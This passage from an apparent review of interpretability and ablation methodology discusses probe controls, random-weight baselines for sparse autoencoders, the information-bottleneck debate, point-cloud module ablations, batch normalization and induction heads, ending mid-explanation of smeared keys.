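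A control should also preserve the shortcut that a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the effect of position and removes everything else. All 50 main probes beat this control on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. They beat it by an average of 0.263 on the language model Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B.

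Even a highly selective probe shows only that the layer's activations contain the information. Later layers may not use it, and testing whether they do requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

### Random weights as a baseline

Hewitt and Liang's untrained network shows how much a probe can achieve before training has shaped the layer. The same baseline can test methods that search for features without naming them in advance, such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers (latents), only a few of which can be active at once. It is meant to undo superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space. Ideally, each latent then stands for one recognisable feature.

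Researchers often have tens of thousands of latents to interpret, so they use a language model. The model describes what the passages that activate a latent have in common. It then uses this description to predict which words in other passages activate the latent, and the accuracy of its predictions gives the latent's interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many settings the trained and randomized models had similar scores, particularly the larger models. As a further control, they replaced a trained model's word vectors with random ones, drawing a new vector each time a word occurred.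 Those scores were close to chance, so a high score requires at least some consistent structure.

The structure may come from the text. Suppose each word vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of feature values, mostly zeros, and D holds the direction for each feature. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a combination of a few features, but along new directions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers with a nonlinear function preserve this sparsity and may even increase it. They leave open whether preserved or increased sparsity explains their results on language models.

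Latents in the later layers of the trained networks represented more complex features than those in the random networks, a difference that the average interpretability score does not capture. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to a single word, such as "small" or "tasks". In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and one in layer 8 of the largest model responded to phrases about economic development.

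A random-weight baseline keeps the architecture and the input but replaces the trained weights with random ones. A result that is equally strong with random weights can't by itself be evidence that the network learned something, while a result that appears only after training can't be explained by the architecture and the input alone. Given Heap and colleagues' finding, a high average score isn't proof of learned features, though trained networks may still contain them.

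Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, while a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's factual answers, this version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. But each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), so this version could still learn a good deal. When the directions were completely fixed, one type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the looser version and 85% after full training.

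Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test is harder to dismiss because the true features are known. They generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses.

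Comparing trained weights with random ones can also separate the effects of a layer's form from those of training. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, made this comparison in nine image networks. They measured how much of the variance in each convolutional layer's own input a linear decoder could rebuild from the layer's output. Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, recoverability in seven of the trained networks started near 1.0 and dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the final layer. Much of this reflects how much a layer compresses its input. When the output had more channels than the input had important directions of variation, the decoder could recover nearly everything at any depth.

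The effect of training on recoverability differed between architectures. To see why, Spiridonov and colleagues gave random weights one trained property at a time. Copying the directions along which the trained weights act (their singular vectors) raised recoverability in 11 of 13 models. Copying how strongly the weights stretch the input along each direction (their singular values) tended to lower it. These effects can offset each other, so training may have changed a layer even when trained and random weights give similar recoverability.

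### The information-bottleneck dispute

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that deep networks learn in two phases. In small fully connected networks, they tracked the mutual information I(X; T), which is the number of bits that a layer's output T provides about the input X, and I(T; Y), the number it provides about the correct label Y. I(T; Y) rose during a short fitting phase, then I(X; T) fell during a longer compression phase, as if the layers were discarding details irrelevant to the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that this compression helps explain why deep networks generalise, or work well on new examples.

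Their networks used tanh, a nonlinear function that levels off at −1 and 1. In 2018, Saxe and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, which has no upper limit, and found no compression phase. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), the ReLU networks still generalised well. The choice of nonlinear function seemed to determine whether a layer compressed its input.

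But the measurement was part of the problem. Nothnagel and Geiger explain in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) that the true mutual information is infinite in a network with continuous inputs and no randomness, so it cannot fall during training. To get a finite number, the 2017 study sorted activations into bins and treated all the values in a bin as identical. In a network without randomness, the estimate of I(X; T) is then the entropy of the binned activations.

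A single neuron with four equally likely inputs shows what can go wrong. The bins are 0.5 wide, and the neuron's weights grow to five times their original size between the two measurements.

| Neuron | Four activations | Bins occupied | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, before | −0.70, −0.20, 0.30, 0.80 | 4 | 2 bits |
| tanh, after | −0.9997, −0.77, 0.91, 0.99997 | 2 | 1 bit |
| ReLU, before | 0.2, 0.7, 1.2, 1.7 | 4 | 2 bits |
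| ReLU, after | 1.0, 3.5, 6.0, 8.5 | 4 | 2 bits |

The tanh activations have moved towards the two limits, and the estimate has halved. Yet all four are still different, so at full precision the neuron has lost no information. The ReLU activations have spread out, and the estimate hasn't changed. Like the tolerance in information discarding, bin width determines which differences count, but it doesn't adjust when the activations grow.

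Binning might also explain the rise in I(X; T) that many studies report early in training. Nothnagel and Geiger note that small starting weights give activations near zero, which occupy few bins and produce a low estimate. As the weights grow, the activations spread into more bins.

Quantized networks avoid binning because their activations can take only a limited set of values, so the mutual information can be computed exactly. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) used them and found compression in the last hidden layer of tanh networks but in none of the hidden layers of ReLU networks. So tanh and ReLU may really differ, though less than the binned measurements suggested.

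Other studies did find compression with ReLU. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several, including one in which it appeared only when training penalised large weights. Spiridonov and colleagues cite another in which it depended on the input containing information irrelevant to the task. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses estimators that adapt to the activations, but warns that the values are highly sensitive to the estimation process. The generalised theory from 2025 shows compression phases for five activation functions, but it uses a new definition of the quantity, so it doesn't settle whether the quantity as originally defined falls.

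Some of the disagreement may be about what to call the effect. Binned estimates fall when inputs of the same class gather into tight clusters. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) connects compression with this clustering, and *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a related bound, in which the variance within each class limits how much superfluous information remains. Clustering changes the representation and may help later layers, even if no information is lost in the strict sense.

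Nothnagel and Geiger returned to the original question with 375 networks whose measured neurons output only 0 or 1. This keeps the mutual information finite, but the estimate is still reliable only for narrow layers. Ten such neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, which 10,000 test images can cover reasonably well, but 20 neurons have more than a million. When nearly every image produces a different pattern, the estimate stays near the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the network does. Many earlier studies have this problem because they measured layers too wide for their data.

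Within the reliable range, most of the experiments showed compression of at least 25% from the peak. One network trained on handwritten digits ended just above log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which suggests that its layer had mostly settled on one pattern per digit. But networks with more compressed layers were not consistently more accurate on held-out data. The relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the penalty on large weights. Compression is common in these networks, but it is not a general explanation of their accuracy on new data. It is not known whether the same holds for wide layers with continuous activations, because the original quantity is infinite for those layers and any finite answer depends on the measure chosen to replace it.

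## Removing a module and adding it to other networks

Researchers can test a design by measuring a layer's features in two networks that differ in one component. Shen and colleagues did this with four modules that others had designed for point-cloud networks. They removed each module from a network that already had it, then added it to networks that lacked it. They concluded that their results verified all four of their hypotheses, but the results support some hypotheses much better than others.

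### The four modules

All four modules compute new features for a point based on its neighbours. In the formulas, N(i) is the set of the K points nearest to point i, and F_i is a table with one column of features for each of those points.

The density module comes from a network called PointConv. It computes

F′_i = F_i diag(w), with w = MLP(density(N(i))).

Here density(N(i)) lists how tightly packed the points are around each neighbour. A two-layer perceptron turns this list into one weight per neighbour, and the module multiplies each neighbour's features by its weight. If two neighbours have feature values of 2 and 4 and weights of 1 and 0.25, the results are 2 and 1. PointConv had the highest adversarial robustness of the seven networks that Shen and colleagues measured on ModelNet40, a dataset of objects in 40 categories. They suspected this module was the reason.

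The coordinate module, also from PointConv, computes

F′_i = F_i Wᵀ, with W = MLP({x_j : j in N(i)}).

The coordinate module uses a one-layer perceptron to turn the neighbours' positions x_j into a table of weights W, and each row of W gives one weighted sum over all the neighbours. For the same two neighbours, with values 2 and 4, the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1) give 3 and −2. The module therefore blends the neighbours, while the density module only rescales each one. PointConv also had the third-lowest rotation non-robustness, and Shen and colleagues hypothesised that the coordinate module makes networks more robust to rotation.

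The multi-scale module describes each point from several neighbourhoods of different sizes and joins the descriptions end to end:

f_i = concat(g(F_i at size K₁), …, g(F_i at size K_T)),

where g is a small network followed by max pooling. A network called Point2Sequence uses neighbourhoods of 16, 32, 64 and 128 points. This hypothesis came from the design itself, which other researchers had introduced to capture context at several scales. Shen and colleagues predicted that it would raise adversarial robustness and lower neighbourhood inconsistency.

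The orientation module comes from PointSIFT, which had the second-lowest rotation non-robustness. It divides the space around a point into eight octants along the x, y and z axes and takes the nearest point in each. If an octant has no point within a set radius, the module uses the central point instead. It arranges the eight sets of features in a 2 × 2 × 2 cube, and three convolutions merge the cube along x, then y, then z, into one list of features. Unlike max pooling, these convolutions take into account which octant each neighbour came from. Shen and colleagues hypothesised that this makes networks more robust to rotation.

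The module's formula implies neither of the hypotheses about rotation. Rotating an object changes its points' coordinates, which changes the weights in W, and moves points from one octant to another. Any gain in rotation robustness therefore has to come from what the network learns. The density module is a more obvious candidate for improving rotation robustness, because rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, but Shen and colleagues tested it only for adversarial robustness.

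### Removing the modules

Shen and colleagues trained networks with and without each module on two sets of objects, ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, and on 3D MNIST, a set of digits represented as point clouds. They removed either all five copies of the density module or all five of the coordinate module from PointConv, and all four copies of the orientation module from PointSIFT. From Point2Sequence, they removed the 16-point neighbourhoods to leave three scales, then the 32-point ones as well to leave two.

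In the table, the first number in each pair is for the original network and the second for the reduced one. Higher is better for adversarial robustness, and lower is better for the other two properties.

| Module and network | Property | ModelNet40 | ShapeNet | 3D MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, PointConv | Adversarial robustness | 2.878 / 2.629 | 2.407 / 2.271 | 2.737 / 2.530 |
| Coordinate, PointConv | Rotation non-robustness | 4.875 / 5.066 | 4.470 / 5.368 | 6.650 / 8.019 |
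| Four or three scales, Point2Sequence | Adversarial robustness | 2.526 / 2.521 | 2.520 / 2.514 | 2.468 / 2.479 |
| Four or two scales, Point2Sequence | Adversarial robustness | 2.526 / 2.513 | 2.520 / 2.488 | 2.468 / 2.460 |
| Four or three scales, Point2Sequence | Neighbourhood inconsistency | 3.184 / 3.332 | 2.815 / 2.992 | 3.097 / 3.342 |
| Four or two scales, Point2Sequence | Neighbourhood inconsistency | 3.184 / 3.148 | 2.815 / 2.947 | 3.097 / 3.431 |
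| Orientation, PointSIFT | Rotation non-robustness | 3.931 / 7.274 | 3.678 / 6.223 | 6.308 / 5.619 |

Eighteen of the 21 comparisons agree with the hypotheses. The density and coordinate modules had the predicted effect on all three datasets. The orientation module had the largest effects, but on 3D MNIST the network was more robust to rotation without it.

The evidence that multiple scales improve adversarial robustness is weak. Going from three scales to four changed robustness by 0.005, 0.006 and −0.011, an average of zero, whereas robustness ranged from 1.994 to 2.878 across the seven networks on ModelNet40. Shen and colleagues write that robustness increased with the number of scales, but on 3D MNIST the version with three scales was the most robust. Neighbourhood inconsistency changed more, and five of its six comparisons went in the predicted direction.

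Testing a hypothesis on the network that prompted it is also a problem. Shen and colleagues suspected the density module because of PointConv's score of 2.878, and they compare the reduced network's score with that same number. If that training run happened to produce an unusually robust network, this chance result would both prompt the hypothesis and appear to confirm it. Adding the module to other networks avoids this problem.

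### Adding the modules to other networks

For this step, Shen and colleagues used Point2Sequence, PointNet++ and RSCNN. PointNet++ applies PointNet repeatedly, first to small regions of an object and then to larger ones. RSCNN has a similar structure but multiplies the features of a point's neighbours by weights that depend on each neighbour's distance and position relative to that point. The versions of PointNet++ and RSCNN used here did not originally have multiple scales. The table shows how much the module improved each property, and a negative number means the module made it worse.

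| Module added | Property | Network | ModelNet40 | ShapeNet | 3D MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Adversarial robustness | PointNet++ | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Density | Adversarial robustness | Point2Sequence | 0.018 | −0.020 | 0.007 |
| Density | Adversarial robustness | RSCNN | 0.028 | 0.110 | 0.004 |
| Coordinate | Rotation non-robustness | PointNet++ | 3.248 | 3.008 | 3.388 |
| Coordinate | Rotation non-robustness | Point2Sequence | 4.543 | 3.434 | 2.536 |
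| Coordinate | Rotation non-robustness | RSCNN | −0.348 | −1.225 | 0.065 |
| Multi-scale | Adversarial robustness | PointNet++ | 0.506 | 0.550 | 0.252 |
| Multi-scale | Adversarial robustness | RSCNN | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.105 |
| Multi-scale | Neighbourhood inconsistency | PointNet++ | 0.399 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
| Multi-scale | Neighbourhood inconsistency | RSCNN | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.531 |
| Orientation | Rotation non-robustness | PointNet++ | 0.902 | 1.031 | 3.018 |
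| Orientation | Rotation non-robustness | Point2Sequence | 3.501 | −0.934 | −2.561 |
| Orientation | Rotation non-robustness | RSCNN | 1.221 | 0.763 | −0.099 |

Of these 39 comparisons, 33 agree with the hypotheses. But the size of a module's effect in its original network poorly predicted its effect in other networks. The density module had an average effect of 0.197 in PointConv and only 0.033 across the other networks. One possible reason is that the other networks received fewer copies of it, with three in PointNet++, two in RSCNN and one in Point2Sequence. Another is that PointConv's other parts may have adapted to the module during training.

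By contrast, removing the coordinate module from PointConv raised rotation non-robustness by an average of only 0.82, while adding it to PointNet++ or Point2Sequence lowered it by more than 3. On ModelNet40, PointNet++'s rotation non-robustness fell from 7.093 to 3.845. Adding the module to RSCNN barely helped on 3D MNIST and made results worse on the other two datasets. This may be because RSCNN already weights neighbours by their positions, so the module duplicates what it does. RSCNN also started with the lowest rotation non-robustness of the seven networks on ModelNet40, which left less room for improvement. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

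The multi-scale module made PointNet++ considerably harder to attack, even though the fourth scale had no average effect in Point2Sequence. Perhaps only the first few scales matter. But the change to PointNet++ was also much larger. In its first stage, the original network described each point using up to 32 neighbours. The revised network used groups of up to 16, 32 and 128 neighbours, each with its own small network, so it had more parameters and could draw on more distant points. Shen and colleagues did not compare it with a network that has the same three branches but a single neighbourhood size, which would isolate the effect of using different scales.

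The orientation module's effect depended heavily on the dataset. Its average benefit in Point2Sequence was close to zero, because a large gain on ModelNet40 offset losses on the other two datasets. On 3D MNIST it increased rotation non-robustness in three of the four networks tested, including the one it came from.

### The effect on accuracy

The supplement by Shen and colleagues gives the accuracy of every network with and without each module. There are 12 comparisons per module, counting both reduced versions of Point2Sequence.

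| Module | Comparisons in which accuracy was higher with it | Largest gain (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 7 of 12 | 5.68 | 0.49 |
| Coordinate | 1 of 12 | 0.61 | 9.79 |
| Multi-scale | 4 of 12 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Orientation | 5 of 12 | 4.58 | 8.76 |

The density and multi-scale modules made little difference to accuracy, with one exception. Adding the density module to Point2Sequence raised its accuracy on 3D MNIST from 93.90% to 99.58%, but raised its adversarial robustness by only 0.007.

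When Shen and colleagues added the coordinate module to other networks, accuracy fell in all nine comparisons, by about three points on average. The largest drop was for Point2Sequence on 3D MNIST, from 87.09% to 77.30%. The orientation module lowered Point2Sequence's accuracy by 3 to 9 points on every dataset.

These losses cast doubt on the claim that the modules make networks robust to rotation. Shen and colleagues trained these particular networks on randomly rotated objects, and their main text says they rotated objects randomly during testing too. So the coordinate module seems to have made PointNet++ worse at recognising rotated objects. Its accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 85.65% to 82.21%, even though its rotation non-robustness almost halved.

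Both can be true because the metric does not measure whether the network gives the right label. Someone who wants better recognition of rotated objects should therefore not choose a module by this metric alone.

### How reliable the comparisons are

Shen and colleagues report one value for each network and property, with no repeated training runs or error ranges, so readers cannot tell whether a difference of 0.005 is larger than the normal variation between runs. The one hint about the size of this variation is that the unmodified Point2Sequence has a rotation non-robustness of 6.890 on 3D MNIST in one comparison and 6.933 in another. If these are two measurements of the same network, RSCNN's gain of 0.065 from the coordinate module is not much larger than the 0.043 difference between them.

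An earlier version of the study, *Utility Analysis of Network Architectures for 3D Point Cloud Processing* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2019), provides better evidence. It reports many of the same comparisons, but its values for rotation non-robustness are often very different. On ModelNet40, PointNet++'s value is 5.000 in the earlier version and 7.093 in the later one, and Point2Sequence's is 5.786 and 9.506. PointConv has the lowest value in the earlier version, but PointSIFT and RSCNN have lower values than PointConv in the later one.

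Of the 18 rotation comparisons that appear in both versions, four changed direction:

- Removing the coordinate module from PointConv made it more robust on ShapeNet in the earlier version (by 1.547) and less robust in the later one (by 0.898).
- Adding the orientation module to PointNet++ made it less robust on ModelNet40 in the earlier version (by 0.505) and more robust in the later one (by 0.902).
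- Adding the orientation module to Point2Sequence helped on both ShapeNet and 3D MNIST in the earlier version (by 2.313 and 1.468) and hurt on both in the later one (by 0.934 and 2.561).

In the first two cases, the accuracies with and without the module match across the two versions to two decimal places, so the trained networks are probably the same and the change must come from how Shen and colleagues measured them. The earlier version doesn't mention the 0.08 cap on the noise, and adding it might explain part of the change. In the two Point2Sequence cases, the accuracy with the module also changed, so they seem to have retrained that network. The rotation results depend on details of both measurement and training, and even an effect of about 1 can reverse.

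The adversarial values are the same in both versions wherever they overlap, so they don't provide such a check. The later version also probably swaps two values in one of its comparisons. It gives the original RSCNN's adversarial robustness as 2.227 on ShapeNet and 2.279 on 3D MNIST in the density comparison, but as 2.279 on ShapeNet and 2.227 on 3D MNIST in the multi-scale comparison. Both modules improve RSCNN on both datasets whichever order is right.

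The overall pattern is still hard to dismiss as chance. If the modules had no effect, about half of the 60 comparisons should go in the predicted direction, but 51 do. However, the comparisons are not all independent, because many share a baseline. For example, all 15 comparisons on PointNet++ show an improvement, but they reuse the same few unmodified networks. If one of those networks was unusually fragile, every module added to it would look helpful.

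The controls are also incomplete. Shen and colleagues note that removing a module generally left the network's depth unchanged but could change its number of parameters. They also tested only 5 of the 12 combinations of the four modules and three properties, so it is unknown, for instance, whether the coordinate module makes networks easier to attack.

Shen and colleagues give possible reasons why the modules work but don't test them. They suggest that the density module hinders attacks because it takes into account the distances between neighbours, and that multiple scales do so by giving the network more capacity. They attribute the rotation results to the coordinate and orientation modules applying nonlinear functions to the neighbours' coordinates. This last explanation is doubtful, because Point2Sequence also applies nonlinear layers to neighbouring points and was the least robust to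 rotation of all seven networks.

The later version measures rotation non-robustness and neighbourhood inconsistency at a fully connected layer close to the output. A change there shows that the network as a whole came to depend on different points, but not what the module's own features represent, since all the layers between the module and the measured layer could also have changed.

"Verified" is therefore too strong a word for the hypotheses as a whole. The most convincing result is that the coordinate module lowers rotation non-robustness in PointNet++ and Point2Sequence. The effect is large, appears on all three datasets and persisted after the change between versions. That hypothesis still needs a condition that excludes networks like RSCNN. The density module probably helps PointConv resist this type of attack, but there is little reason to expect it to help other networks much. Multiple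 scales seem to make neighbouring points matter more equally, but they have a substantial effect on adversarial robustness only in PointNet++. The orientation module has no consistent effect across datasets.

### Later work on point clouds

In their follow-up study, Shen and colleagues measured sensitivity to rotation differently. They divided each object into 32 regions and calculated each region's Shapley value, which is its contribution to the score for the correct class, averaged over different sets of other visible regions. They repeated this with the object turned by up to 45 degrees around each axis. A region's sensitivity is the difference between its highest and lowest contribution, relative to the total size of all the contributions.

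By this measure, PointConv was the least sensitive of five ordinary networks on ModelNet10, a smaller set of objects, scoring 0.145 while the other four ranged from 0.159 to 0.174. On ShapeNet it was the most sensitive, scoring 0.168 while the others ranged from 0.107 to 0.142. The error ranges overlap. PointConv's apparent robustness to rotation, which had suggested the coordinate hypothesis, therefore depends on the dataset and the measure. The follow-up compares whole networks, so it can't show whether the module has the same effect under the new measure.

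Randomly rotating the training objects reduced PointNet's sensitivity from 0.155 to 0.057 and that of another network, DGCNN, from 0.173 to 0.052. Training on rotations chosen to cause errors reduced DGCNN's sensitivity further, to 0.036. This kind of training can reduce accuracy. When Shen and colleagues trained a simpler version of DGCNN against both rotations and shifts in position, its accuracy on ModelNet10 was 91.0%, compared with 95.1% after normal training.

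Building rotation invariance into the architecture worked better still. When Shen and colleagues revised PointNet++ and DGCNN using an existing rotation-invariant design, the networks' sensitivities to rotation fell to 0.002 and 0.010. The architecture also affected sensitivity to moving an object without turning it. On ModelNet10, this sensitivity was about 0.0002 for PointConv, which uses only the relative positions of points, and 0.110 for PointNet, which uses absolute positions. When a layer's form guarantees a property, measurements confirm it by a wide margin. The coordinate and orientation modules have no such guarantee, and their effects are much less consistent.

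Research on adversarial robustness has also raised doubts about relying on a single attack. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) criticises the field's focus on attackers who know everything about a network, including its weights. Shen and colleagues' measure assumes such an attacker, because it uses the network under attack to search for the smallest harmful shift. A module that makes this search harder may not protect against an attacker who lacks this knowledge, or who adds or deletes points instead of moving them.

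More recent designs often change several things at once, which makes it harder to credit any one component. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud* proposes both an architecture meant to smooth out adversarial perturbations and a new data augmentation method. In *KPConvX*, Thomas, Tsai and colleagues (2024) attribute the success of the networks that overtook KPConv, an older design, to both updated architectures and better training. The exact way of combining neighbours' features may matter less for accuracy than the rest of the network, since quite different methods perform about equally well inside the same deep residual network.

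*Beyond Defenses* (2026) offers another explanation of why point-cloud networks are easy to attack. It hypothesises that the geometry of a network's features does not match that of the object's surface, so a small movement along the surface can cause a large change in the features. It adds a training term to align the two geometries. This suggests a test missing from Shen and colleagues' experiments. If the density or multi-scale module protects a network by reducing this mismatch, the mismatch should shrink when the module is added and grow when it is removed.

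## Testing why a component works

A component can have the effect its designers predicted, but for a different reason. Shen and colleagues compared point-cloud networks with and without a module. Such a comparison can show that the module has an effect but not why, because every explanation of the effect predicts the same difference. To choose between explanations, researchers have to change the supposed cause and leave the rest of the component alone. They have done this for batch normalization and for induction heads, a copying mechanism in transformers.

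### Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

Batch normalization standardises each activation over a small batch of training examples. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to reduce internal covariate shift, their term for the change in the distribution of a network's activations as its weights change during training. They compared the later layers to a separate network whose training data keeps changing, because changes in the early layers alter the later layers' inputs and force them to readjust. They also noted that the sigmoid function is nearly flat for large positive and negative inputs, so a shift that pushes many activations into the flat parts makes the gradients almost vanish and slows learning.

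With Ioffe and Szegedy's layer, a leading image classifier reached its original accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. This was strong evidence that the layer speeds up training but weaker evidence for their explanation of why, because they named other ways the layer could help. For example, it makes gradients depend less on the scale of the weights, which allows a higher learning rate.

If batch normalization speeds up training by stabilizing each layer's inputs, making them unstable again after normalization should remove the benefit. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this by training three versions of a VGG image network on CIFAR-10: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalization layer. The noise replaced each normalized activation a with s·a + m. At every training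 step, they drew a new typical scale s between 1 and 1.25 and a typical shift m between −0.5 and 0.5 for each unit, then varied both slightly from example to example. A unit's activations might therefore centre on 0.4 at one step and on −0.3 at the next.

The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and both did much better than the network without normalization. Yet the noisy network's activations were less stable than the unnormalized network's. Adding the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network stopped it from training at all.

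So batch normalization can speed up training without keeping the means and variances of layer inputs stable. It may still help a network tolerate shifts. Each normalization layer removes much of the shift caused by the noise before it, so the shift can't build up from layer to layer as it can in an unnormalized network.

The test was informative only because the noisy network trained well. Slow training would have been ambiguous, since noise can harm training in ways unrelated to Ioffe and Szegedy's hypothesis.

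Means and variances may be the wrong way to measure the shift, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a second definition, based on how much a layer has to adjust when the layers before it change. They computed the gradient G for one layer's weights, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the gradient again to get G′. They defined the shift as the distance ‖G − G′‖.

Suppose a network with two weights predicts w₂w₁x, and its loss is half the squared error. With x = 1, a target of 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the gradient for w₂ is (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.25. If training moves w₁ to 0.6, the gradient for w₂ becomes (0.6 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.24, so the shift is 0.01.

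By this measure, networks with batch normalization had at least as much shift as those without it. The difference was clearest in a 25-layer linear network. Changing the earlier layers hardly affected the gradients when the network had no batch normalization, but when it did, the gradients before and after the change were almost uncorrelated. The network still trained much better with batch normalization.

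### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization instead smooths the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the weights. Each training step relies on the gradient at the current weights, so a large step is safe only if the gradient stays similar along the way. To measure this, they moved different distances along the gradient at many points in training and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. Both varied less with batch normalization. Early in training, the gradient changed close to 100 times as much without it.

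They also derived part of this effect from the layer's formula. Take one unit's activations for a batch of m examples, with standard deviation σ, and let ŷ be the normalized activations, which the layer then multiplies by its learned scale γ. If ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to these activations without batch normalization, and ∇L̂ the gradient with it, then

‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) (‖∇L‖² − ⟨1, ∇L⟩²/m − ⟨∇L, ŷ⟩²/m).

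The angle brackets stand for dot products, and 1 is a list of m ones. Adding the same number to every activation in the batch, or stretching them all away from their mean by the same factor, leaves ŷ unchanged. The loss therefore has no slope in either direction, which is why the two terms are subtracted. For a gradient of (3, 1, 1, −1) and normalized activations of (1, 1, −1, −1), each subtracted term is 4. If γ = σ, the squared length of the gradient falls from 12 to 4. If γ is much larger than σ, the gradient can grow, although Santurkar and colleagues note that σ tends to be large in practice.

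In another experiment, Santurkar and colleagues divided the activations by other measures of their size, such as the average absolute value or the maximum. These networks trained about as well as those with batch normalization, and their loss surfaces were similarly smooth, but their activations shifted more than in unnormalized networks. This is further evidence against the original explanation and fits the new one. But they did not run the equivalent of the noise test on their own explanation, which would be to keep batch normalization and make the loss surface rough again. Every network that trained quickly also had a smoother surface, so the smoothness could be a by-product of whatever speeds up training.

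Other explanations appeared in the same year. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) proposes that batch normalization helps by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction. Weight normalization also separates them, without normalizing activations, and speeds up training in a similar way. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) argues that the success of batch normalization can be explained without internal covariate shift, though it doesn't deny that the shift exists. It also argues that the idea is too vague to refute easily. For example, a defender could reject both of Santurkar and colleagues' definitions of the shift and propose a third.

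*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes one explanation of why batch normalization works in residual networks, which is that it gives most blocks little influence at the start of training, so the network behaves like a shallower one. Researchers reproduced this effect without batch normalization, by changing the starting weights or adding an adjustable factor to the residual connection, and got similar results. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than observing that batch normalization and the effect occur together.

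Textbooks still disagree about why batch normalization works. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that reducing internal covariate shift does not seem to be a valid explanation. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) prefers the explanation that batch normalization smooths the loss surface, partly because this is easier to test, but treats the two explanations as complementary. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches the 2015 explanation that batch normalization reduces internal covariate shift.

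The evidence counts against stable input distributions as the main reason batch normalization works, but no single explanation has replaced this one, and the method probably helps in several ways. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes one that the method's inventors did not intend. Some activation functions have mostly positive outputs, which makes weights drift towards negative values, and subtracting the mean suppresses this drift. Many newer normalization layers don't subtract the mean, and some replacements for normalization, such as DynamicTanh, compute no statistics.

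### Induction heads and smeared keys

If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", a language model can use this to predict "Dursley" the next time it reaches "Mrs". An induction head makes this kind of prediction, continuing A B … A with B. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for "Dursley" then records that "Mrs" came before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this record to attend to "Dursley" and makes it a more likely prediction.

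A single standard layer struggles with this because the key for "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer's size must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length, where size is the number of heads times the length of the token vectors times the bits of precision. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and precision that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

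The proof uses a sequence that hides k bits among other tokens and ends with a query for one of the bits. A single attention layer condenses all the hidden bits into a weighted average and a total for each head, and neither depends on which bit the query is for. These numbers must therefore contain enough information to recover any of the k bits, which is impossible if they take up fewer than k bits.

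Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss on the 500th token from the loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, just as induction heads appeared. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. But something else could have caused both changes in the deeper models, and one-layer models differ from them in many other ways.

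To test the explanation, Olsson and colleagues gave each head direct access to the previous token by changing, or "smearing", its keys:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}.

Here k_j is the key for token j, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns the learned number α into a value between 0 and 1. Each head has its own α, and the queries and values are unchanged.

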